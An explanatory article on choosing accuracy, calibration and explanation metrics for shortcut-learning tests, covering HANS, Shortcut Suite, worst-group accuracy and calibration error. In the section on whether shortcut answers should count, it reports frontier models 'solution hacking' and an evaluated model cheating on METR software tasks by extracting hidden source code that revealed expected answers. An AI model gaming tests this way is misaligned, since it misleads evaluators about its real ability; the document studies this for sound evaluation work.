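# Accuracy, calibration and explanation scores in tests for shortcut learning: choosing, combining and validating them

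## What a shortcut test is and what it can score

A shortcut test is a set of items that shows whether a machine-learning model does its task or follows a cue that merely correlates with the right answer. An ordinary benchmark cannot show this, since a model can score high either way. Researchers at first scored shortcut tests only on accuracy, the share of correct answers. Some now also score the model's confidence and explanations. Anyone who designs or judges a test then has several scores to choose from, and sometimes a single score that combines them.

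### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) established the current use of the word "shortcut" by grouping failures from several branches of machine learning under that term. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. More specifically, a shortcut gives right answers on ordinary test data because of a cue unrelated to the task, and fails when that cue is absent or misleading. For example, the paper describes an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. It also describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a decent guess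 by combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

Ordinary test data don't reveal this because developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue that works in the first also works in the second. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and testing it on similar pictures can't reveal which rule it has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, a small network that had done very well fell to random guessing, because it had learned position.

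A model can learn such a rule only if the data contain the correlation it relies on. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "spurious correlation" for an association in the data between a label and an inessential feature of the input, and "shortcut" for such a correlation once a model has learned it. Finding a cue in a dataset does not show that a given model uses it, so datasets and models need different tests. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, tests the dataset. Three language models try to answer each item without seeing the question, and their majority vote decides whether the item contains a shortcut.

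### Separating the cue from the task

The tester needs items on which following the cue and doing the task lead to different answers. Natural language inference (NLI) is a convenient task for this. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Suppose the premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The professor recommended the bankers".

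The premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" leaves open whether the professor also recommended them, so the right answer for the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" is neutral. But the hypothesis appears word for word inside the premise, and a model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the item wrong. This is a cue-conflicting item, one on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Changing "near" to "and" makes the premise entail the hypothesis, which produces a cue-aligned item, on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that works out who did what should get both items right, whereas the tester knows in advance that a model that matches strings should miss the cue-conflicting one.

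*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set built on this principle, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS targets three rules, each a special case of the one before. The lexical overlap rule says that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, the subsequence rule that it entails any continuous stretch of itself, and the constituent rule that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. Models trained on MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, could be expected to learn these rules. In its training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 1,274 examples that support the subsequence rule and 72 that contradict it, so the rule is right on about 95% of the pairs to which it applies. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template,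 30,000 in all. The example with the manager and the professor fits one of the subsequence templates. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart on these sentences.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then the state of the art, almost always answered the cue-aligned half of HANS correctly. On the cue-conflicting half, their accuracy was in most cases below 10%. This suggests that they were following a rule, since a model that was merely confused should score near 50%. Difficulty does not explain the result either. Online workers got only 76% of a sample of HANS right, but they did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Models of this type still show the pattern. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, a conventionally trained BERT scored between 1% and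 10% on the three cue-conflicting subsets and 52% on HANS overall. The overall score alone would suggest that the model was guessing.

However, every pair in HANS contains the cue, so a model that always answered "entailment" would get the same results as one that relied on the cue. The four 2019 models' good accuracy on MultiNLI rules this out for them. A bias against entailment can also raise a model's HANS score. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. When a formal graph of each sentence's meaning was added to the prompt, accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs made the model more likely to deny entailment, which helps on the cue-conflicting half of HANS whether or not the model understands the sentences any better. A shortcut test score is therefore hard to interpret without a score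 on ordinary data.

Testers can also plant the cue themselves, so they know exactly which items carry it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) inserted a tag such as "WEB_INDEX_742" into factual training questions that an agent needs to search to answer. After training, the agent made more needless searches on maths problems that carried the tag. This test detects the shortcut from the agent's actions, whereas HANS detects it only from answers. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), one cue is a sentence in the prompt reporting what a Stanford professor thinks the answer is. The professor is always right, so the model can copy the answer without solving the problem, and accuracy on these items cannot reveal the copying.

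### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the NLI tests to large language models with Shortcut Suite, which they introduced in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. They started from a Standard set of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs, balanced across the labels, and added six sets, each with one kind of cue.

| Set | Construction | Answer the cue points to |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 3,000 HANS pairs; the hypothesis reuses words of the premise | Entailment |
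| Subsequence | 3,000 HANS pairs; the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise | Entailment |
| Constituent | 3,000 HANS pairs; the hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | Entailment |
| Negation | Standard pairs plus a tautology with a negation word, at the end of the hypothesis | Contradiction |
| Position | Standard pairs plus a tautology five times over, at the start or end of either sentence | None specified |
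| Style | Standard pairs with the premise in Bible English | None specified |

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues introduced the tautologies in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). A tautology is always true, so joining one to a hypothesis with "and" doesn't change when the hypothesis is true, and the pair keeps its label. One hypothesis in Shortcut Suite ends "and green is not red". The phrase is irrelevant to the inference, but it contains "not", and models trained on NLI data tend to take negation words as a sign of contradiction. A model that relies on "not" to predict contradiction will be wrong when the true label is entailment or neutral.

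Naik and colleagues checked whether people can still label such odd sentences, using two of their own sets. Human labels matched the original ones on 91% of pairs with "and true is true" after the hypothesis, and on 85% of pairs with the same phrase five times after the premise, which is similar to the agreement on unaltered MultiNLI. Not all the phrases in Shortcut Suite are as safe. For example, "and history never change" is ungrammatical and not a logical truth.

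The last two rows of the table, Position and Style, raise a larger difficulty because Yuan and colleagues don't say which label the cue should lead a model to predict, so nobody can sort the items into cue-aligned and cue-conflicting ones. A drop in accuracy on these sets shows that irrelevant text or unfamiliar wording harms the model's performance, but not that the model follows a shortcut. In addition, a text-rewriting model produced the premises in the Style set, and the paper describes no human check that the labels were still correct afterwards. The Negation set does have a predicted wrong answer, "contradiction", but the paper gives a single accuracy for the whole set, including the pairs for which "contradiction" is correct. Only the three sets from HANS have separate figures for cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items.

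The main experiments test eight models with four prompt styles each: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Zero-shot prompts contain only the task, and few-shot prompts add three solved examples. The other two styles are chain-of-thought versions of these, which also ask for a step-by-step analysis before the answer. The five metrics are accuracy, a confidence score and three explanation scores. The confidence score is the percentage the model gives when prompted for its confidence. The explanation scores measure similarity to the prompt, freedom from contradiction, and the average of the two.

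These models, with a few additions in an appendix, date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are almost no guide to how a current model would perform. The suite is still useful as an example of metric design because its formulas, weights and code are public, and a reader can trace the consequences of each choice.

### Answers, confidence and explanations

Those five metrics cover three questions a tester can ask about any item: whether the answer is right, whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether its explanation is good.

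Models, including recent ones, can reach a right answer by an invalid method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how frontier models solve hard science and mathematics problems. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, came from guessing, enumeration or similar methods. For example, one problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root and tried nearby primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean an invalid method of solution, whether or not a cue in the data suggested it, so their percentages do not measure reliance on cues. The percentages are also rough, because the automatic judge used to produce them agreed with human experts on only about three-quarters of solutions. Even so, they suggest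 that accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure of what a model can do.

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A tester can read it from the probabilities the model computes for each possible output, or prompt the model to state it in words, as Yuan and colleagues did. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of answers with 80% confidence are right. Measuring calibration requires many answers and a record of which were right. A shortcut can be especially damaging to calibration if the model's confidence is as high on the cue-conflicting items as on the others.

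An explanation can be good in two senses. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible people find it, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the answer. An explanation can be strong in one and weak in the other, as the item about the manager illustrates. Gemini-Pro answered "entailment" and in its analysis called the two sentences "syntactically identical". The sentences plainly differ, so a careful reader would rate the explanation low on plausibility. But it may be fairly faithful if the model reached its answer by matching strings of words. A smoother explanation that never mentioned the resemblance might have scored better with readers and revealed less. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model's explanation is faithful.

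### Two invented models

A simple hypothetical test of two models shows how much the choice of measure matters. Of its 1,000 items, 900 are cue-aligned and 100 are cue-conflicting. This is close to the mix that McCoy and colleagues found for lexical overlap in MultiNLI, where 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. Each model assigns the same confidence to every item.

| | Right on the 900 cue-aligned items | Right on the 100 cue-conflicting items | Confidence on every item |
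|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Which of the two is more robust?

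## Choosing the accuracy figures

For the purposes of a shortcut test, model B is more robust, because its accuracy is the same whether or not the cue points to the right answer. But model A has the higher average accuracy, which is the most common measure. A gets 900 of the 1,000 items right (882 cue-aligned and 18 cue-conflicting), and B gets 850.

### Four summaries of the same answers

Suppose a test has N items split into k groups of sizes n₁ to nₖ, and the model's accuracies on those groups are a₁ to aₖ. In the example, the two groups are the cue-aligned and the cue-conflicting items. For the gap in the table, the ordinary set is all 1,000 items, because their mix is close to MultiNLI's, and the shortcut set is the 100 cue-conflicting items.

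| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (n₁a₁ + … + nₖaₖ) / N | 90% | 85% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | (a₁ + … + aₖ) / k | 58% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | min(a₁, …, aₖ) | 18% | 85% |
| Gap | accuracy on the ordinary set − accuracy on the shortcut set | 72 points | 0 points |

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so it only predicts how often a model will be right on data with the same mix of items. For example, A's average drops below B's once cue-conflicting items make up more than about 16% of the data.

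Group-balanced accuracy counts every group equally, whatever its size, but very different models can get the same score. A's 58% could also come from a model that gets 58% in both groups, which would be poor at the task but wouldn't depend on the cue. The gap isn't enough on its own either, since a model that guesses at random on every item has a gap of about zero.

Worst-group accuracy is harder to misread, because a high value means the model does well in every group. Researchers usually define each group as a combination of label and cue. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, the label is waterbird or landbird and the cue is a water or land background, which gives four groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends the measure to several cues. One of its benchmarks, UrbanCars, has eight groups, because it has two labels and two cues (the background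 and a second object in the picture), each with two possible values.

Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), conventional training on Waterbirds gave 90.7% accuracy on average and 64.9% in the worst group. For the same dataset and conventional training, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports 81.1% on average and 34.4% in one group. These worst-group baselines differ by about 30 points, so a new training method's score means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

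Recent work on image classifiers still uses worst-group accuracy as the main robustness figure, usually reported with an average. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, report both on four of their five benchmarks. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reports worst-group accuracy with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition.

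### How far to trust the lowest group

The worst group is often the smallest, which makes its accuracy the least certain number in the results. A's 18% comes from only 100 items. The standard error of an accuracy a on n items is √(a(1 − a)/n), here 3.8 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or ±7.5 points. A's true accuracy on cue-conflicting items could therefore be anywhere from about 10.5% to 25.5%. On the 900 cue-aligned items, the margin is less than one point. Reducing the margin for the worst group to ±2 points would take about 1,400 cue-conflicting items. The uncertainty is too small to change the ranking of A and B, but it would hide a difference of a few points between two training methods.

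Taking the minimum also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of ten groups, chance will push some of the measured accuracies above 85% and others below, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. With 100 items in each group, the expected minimum is about 79%, and with 25 items it is about 73%. The model would appear to have a weak group although it has none. More groups make the bias larger, so a benchmark that divides its items more finely will tend to give the same model a lower score. A tester can largely avoid this by finding the worst group on one half of the items and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

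The same noise affects decisions during development. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that having few minority-group examples in the validation data made the choice between models or settings unreliable. Garg and colleagues build this uncertainty into their selection rule. Their classifier is a tree that grows in steps, and they accept a deeper tree unless its lowest group accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. The standard error depends on the number of items in the worst group, so with 100 items and a previous best of 85%, the rule allows a drop of up to 7 points.

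### Shortcut Suite's accuracies by label

The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, that Yuan and colleagues report. For the HANS sets, the first figure in each pair is for entailment (cue-aligned) items and the second is for non-entailment (cue-conflicting) items.

| Model and prompt | Standard | Constituent | Subsequence | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.6 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 100.0 |
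| GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot | 56.7 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 69.5 / 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 49.4 | 48.8 / 75.9 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 53.9 / 96.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, zero-shot | 57.7 | 77.8 / 34.9 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 66.9 / 40.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, few-shot | 57.8 | 99.6 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 100.0 / 3.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, few-shot | 35.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

The two rows for LLaMA2-Chat-70B show that a pooled figure can hide a large drop on one class of items. Adding three solved examples to the prompt left the model's accuracy on the Standard set unchanged and lowered its pooled accuracy on lexical overlap only slightly, from 53.8% to 51.8%. But its accuracy on the non-entailment items fell from 40.7% to 3.6%.

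ChatGLM3-6B is the extreme case. It gave the same answer every time on the HANS sets, which its pooled accuracy of 50% on each set doesn't reveal. It probably did the same on the other sets, since its accuracy of 35.6% on the Standard set is close to the third that a model would get right by always answering "entailment". Its results therefore show that it wasn't doing the task, but not whether it responds to word overlap. The gap would also be misleading here, because the model's drop of just three points from Standard to Negation could be mistaken for robustness.

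The GPT-3.5-Turbo results are better evidence of a shortcut. With zero-shot prompts, the model chose "neutral" too often on the Standard set, but on the Constituent set it did much better on entailment than on non-entailment. A model that favours other labels on ordinary pairs but favours "entailment" when the cue is present is probably responding to the cue. Mistral-7B also overused "neutral" on the Standard set, but it did better on non-entailment in all three HANS sets, so a general label preference could explain much of its pattern.

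Comparing accuracy across sets is harder because chance levels differ, so a 20-point drop from Standard doesn't mean the same thing on every set. The Standard set has three labels, so random guessing gets 33%. HANS has two, and Yuan and colleagues take 50% as the chance level there. That figure may be wrong, because their zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt offers three labels. If they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, a model choosing at random would score 67% on non-entailment items and 33% on entailment items.

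GPT-4 scored 54.3% on the Negation set with zero-shot prompts, but the results aren't split by label. Its accuracy on the cue-conflicting pairs could be anywhere from 31%, if it got all the contradiction pairs right (a third of the set), to 81%, if it got none of them right. That range is too wide to tell whether negation words misled GPT-4 more than the constituent cue did.

### When benchmarks rank methods differently

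A tester who has chosen worst-group accuracy still has to choose a benchmark, and that choice can reverse the result. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published scores for training methods meant to reduce reliance on cues. DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Saturation can't explain this, since the methods' scores varied by similar amounts on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

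The rank of a single method is fragile, however. In Bell and colleagues' own results, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds. The disagreement between benchmarks is the more important finding, and they propose three requirements to explain which benchmarks to trust:

- **ERM failure.** Conventional training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), should produce unequal accuracy across groups. Otherwise there is no shortcut problem for a method to fix.
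- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

Bell and colleagues measure ERM failure by the standard deviation of a conventional model's accuracy across groups, and discriminative power by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Convergent validity needs a definition of "similar". For this they introduce a statistic, K, that estimates how much of a task's difficulty comes from the cue:

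K = log [ P(Y | X, R) / P(Y | X, O) ]

X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test data. O is a conventionally trained model, and R is the same model trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which makes the cue less useful. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, and zero if it makes no difference. To check K, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between background and label, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

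They then correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies between pairs of benchmarks. If a benchmark has convergent validity, its correlation with other benchmarks should weaken as the difference in K grows. The last column below gives the strength of this relationship.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
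| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI meets the first two but lacks convergent validity, which Bell and colleagues attribute to researchers using it for a purpose it wasn't built for. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting did not help its worst group, which may explain why its results disagree with those from Waterbirds. Methods averaged only 37.8% accuracy on that group, but mostly for reasons other than reliance on a cue, so a low worst-group accuracy may mean only that the group is hard.

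The three tests are less firm than the requirements they are meant to check. Bell and colleagues set no cut-off for passing, and some decisions are close. ImageNetBG fails on discriminative power with a spread of 2.2 points, while a control dataset of animals and plants passes with 3.0. K requires group labels and depends on the model, so they could not compare K between image and text benchmarks. The high convergent validity of Waterbirds may also be partly due to Citybirds, a copy they made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two benchmarks have the same K and could be expected to agree.

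They advise averaging only over valid benchmarks, or picking the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. Averaging over valid benchmarks led to a better choice of method on six of nine datasets. Using the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of eight, including one tie. Some gains were tiny. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.3%.

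Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA, a set of face photographs, as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels could reinforce harmful views. Garg and colleagues still use it in 2026, as does *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*.

### Whether a shortcut answer should count

Every measure so far gives full credit for a right answer, however the model reached it. Ren and colleagues also calculate scores that give no credit for the invalid methods described earlier, which they call "solution hacking". A solution is a hack if a guess, a search or a remembered result replaces an essential step, so the same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. For example, testing candidate roots is legitimate if the method is accepted and the search covers every possibility. Recalling a likely answer and checking it against a single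 condition is a hack if other answers also meet that condition.

The study's hack labels cover 300 solutions by three frontier models, 107 of which an automatic auditor had flagged. Twenty-one experts with PhDs in the relevant fields labelled the solutions without seeing the auditor's verdicts, and judged 35% of them to be hacked. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study can't measure how often two experts would agree.

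Ren and colleagues used these labels to build and check the judge for the main study, a majority vote of three language models. The judge missed 39% of the hacks the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their hacking rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. This is plausible for hard problems but less certain for models that seldom hack, since false alarms make up more of the errors when there are few hacks to miss.

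The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones. The two harder levels also include weak models that the easiest level leaves out. Among only the strongest current model of each family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

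Refusing credit for hacked answers changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest ordinary accuracy at 48.1%, ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. When only correct answers that were not hacked count, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth place to second, but that result is less certain because Gemini was one of the three judges. It could not vote on its own solutions, so they counted as hacked only if both other judges agreed.

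An experiment with prompts suggests that the models could not have derived many of the hacked answers. Under the strictest instruction not to use shortcuts, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were right and not hacked fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, probably because the instruction also discouraged some valid solutions. This share should have risen if the models could have solved the hacked problems properly.

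Whether a hacked answer deserves credit depends on what the score is for. Someone who just needs the six primes in the earlier example is well served by a search. A test of number theory is not, because the search bypasses the reasoning it is supposed to measure. (Scoring an item as right only if its reasoning is also right is one way to combine measures, which a later section takes up.)

This decision can change a headline result by a large factor. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the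 expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

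Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026) reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Counting the attempts as failures could understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but publishing all of them lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule for scoring these attempts.

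### Answering without the question

A choices-only test removes the question from a multiple-choice item and leaves only the answer options. If a model still scores well above chance, the options must contain some clue to the answer. *BenchMarker* shows why these scores, which researchers have often treated as a measure of shortcuts, overstate the problem: a model can also find the answer by inferring the missing question. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could use a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling and answer it.

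The toolkit therefore also has each model guess the missing question. It flags an item only if the model finds the right answer and its guess doesn't match the real question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% remained flagged after this check. Another language model judges whether the questions match. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items. Calling every item unflawed would have matched the labels on 64%.

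Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models. When the models could see the question, their accuracy averaged over the 12 benchmarks was 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest, so the clues in the options apparently did little to inflate ordinary scores.

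## Choosing the calibration figures

Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same whether the model was 55% or 95% confident in it. Calibration figures take confidence into account, but they can be just as misleading about shortcuts. In the invented test, model A's 90% confidence equals its average accuracy, so its error on the most common calibration measure is zero. Yet A is just as confident on the cue-conflicting items, most of which it gets wrong.

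### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy over many answers. The tester sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin Bₘ, the tester takes the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

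ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 65% confidence and 55% accuracy. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. ECE does not distinguish the two.

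The number of bins affects ECE. Wide bins can hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold few answers, so their accuracy will differ from their confidence by chance alone. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so these chance errors add up. For example, a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers and about 0.10 with 100. A shortcut test with 100 cue-conflicting items could therefore show a sizeable calibration error for a perfectly calibrated model.

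Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. Models tend to be confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave the lower ones nearly empty. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that estimates of calibration error were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers, and that the best number of bins depended on the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number of bins that minimises its bound on the bias. There is no standard choice, so a report should state the number and type of bins.

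The tester also has to decide which probabilities to check. The usual version of ECE checks only the probability of the model's chosen answer. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) uses this version to argue that well-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, a claim discussed in a later section. A stricter version checks the probability of every label. If a model gives "neutral" a probability of 30% on many items, "neutral" should be the correct label for 30% of them, including those where the model chose another label.

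This decision is awkward for HANS, which has two labels, while most NLI models have three. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, its top answer is entailment. But if the tester adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities, the answer becomes non-entailment with 60% confidence. The merging rule therefore changes both the confidence and whether the answer is right.

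### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

Three other measures do not use bins. In the formulas, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)² | 0 |
| Log loss | −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)] | 0 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one (ties count half) | 1 |

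The Brier score and log loss both reward confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, but log loss penalizes confident errors much more. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 2.3 to the log loss total. At 99.9%, it adds almost 1 to the Brier total and 6.9 to the log loss total, and at 100%, log loss is infinite. Language models' stated confidence is often 100%, so a tester who uses log loss has to cap the stated values, for instance at 99%, and the result then depends on the cap. The Brier score is usually the safer choice for stated confidence.

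AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. A model that is 99% confident when right and 98% confident when wrong gets a perfect AUROC, although its confidence is far too high on the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore treat AUROC as a measure of ranking, not of calibration. It is still useful when the only aim is to decide which answers to check first.

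### Why a constant confidence can score zero

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. The Brier score has this property. If the true probability is p and the model reports c, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p. Log loss is also proper. (Some rules also set a value for declining to answer, which matters when combining scores.)

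ECE isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, even if some answers are almost certainly right and others almost certainly wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of methods of estimating confidence, some of which use labelled answers to adjust the model's scores. On two benchmarks, some of these methods flattened the scores and reached what the paper calls "degenerate near-zero ECE", so the paper doesn't highlight the lowest ECE on those benchmarks.

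The Brier score has a different weakness because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is always right but only 70% confident has a Brier score of 0.09 and an ECE of 0.30. Model A has the same Brier score and an ECE of zero.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and a percentage confidence, and the main measure of calibration was the Brier score. The baseline was 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence. Five models did worse than that. But a model that is always 70% confident and right on 70% of questions is perfectly calibrated on average, and it would also do worse, scoring 0.21. Only a score above 0.25 is clear evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model's expected score can't exceed that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was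 well above it, at 0.367.

The study also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, and the study describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. But both have a Brier score of 0.103, and this tie is weak support for the conclusion.

### The example with confidence included

A third model makes it easier to see what each measure rewards. Model C gives the same answers as A, but its confidence is 98% on cue-aligned items and 18% on cue-conflicting ones, which matches its accuracy in each group. The table gives the results on the original mix of 900 cue-aligned and 100 cue-conflicting items, and on an even mix.

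| Measure | A, 900/100 | A, 500/500 | B, either mix | C, 900/100 | C, 500/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.346 | 0.1375 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

A scores better than B on ECE, the Brier score and log loss with the original mix, but B, the more robust model, scores better on all three with the even mix. The result depends on the mix even when the tester uses a proper scoring rule. A has the better Brier score until cue-conflicting items make up about 17% of the test, and the better ECE until they make up 22.5%, so a tester could make either model win by changing the proportions.

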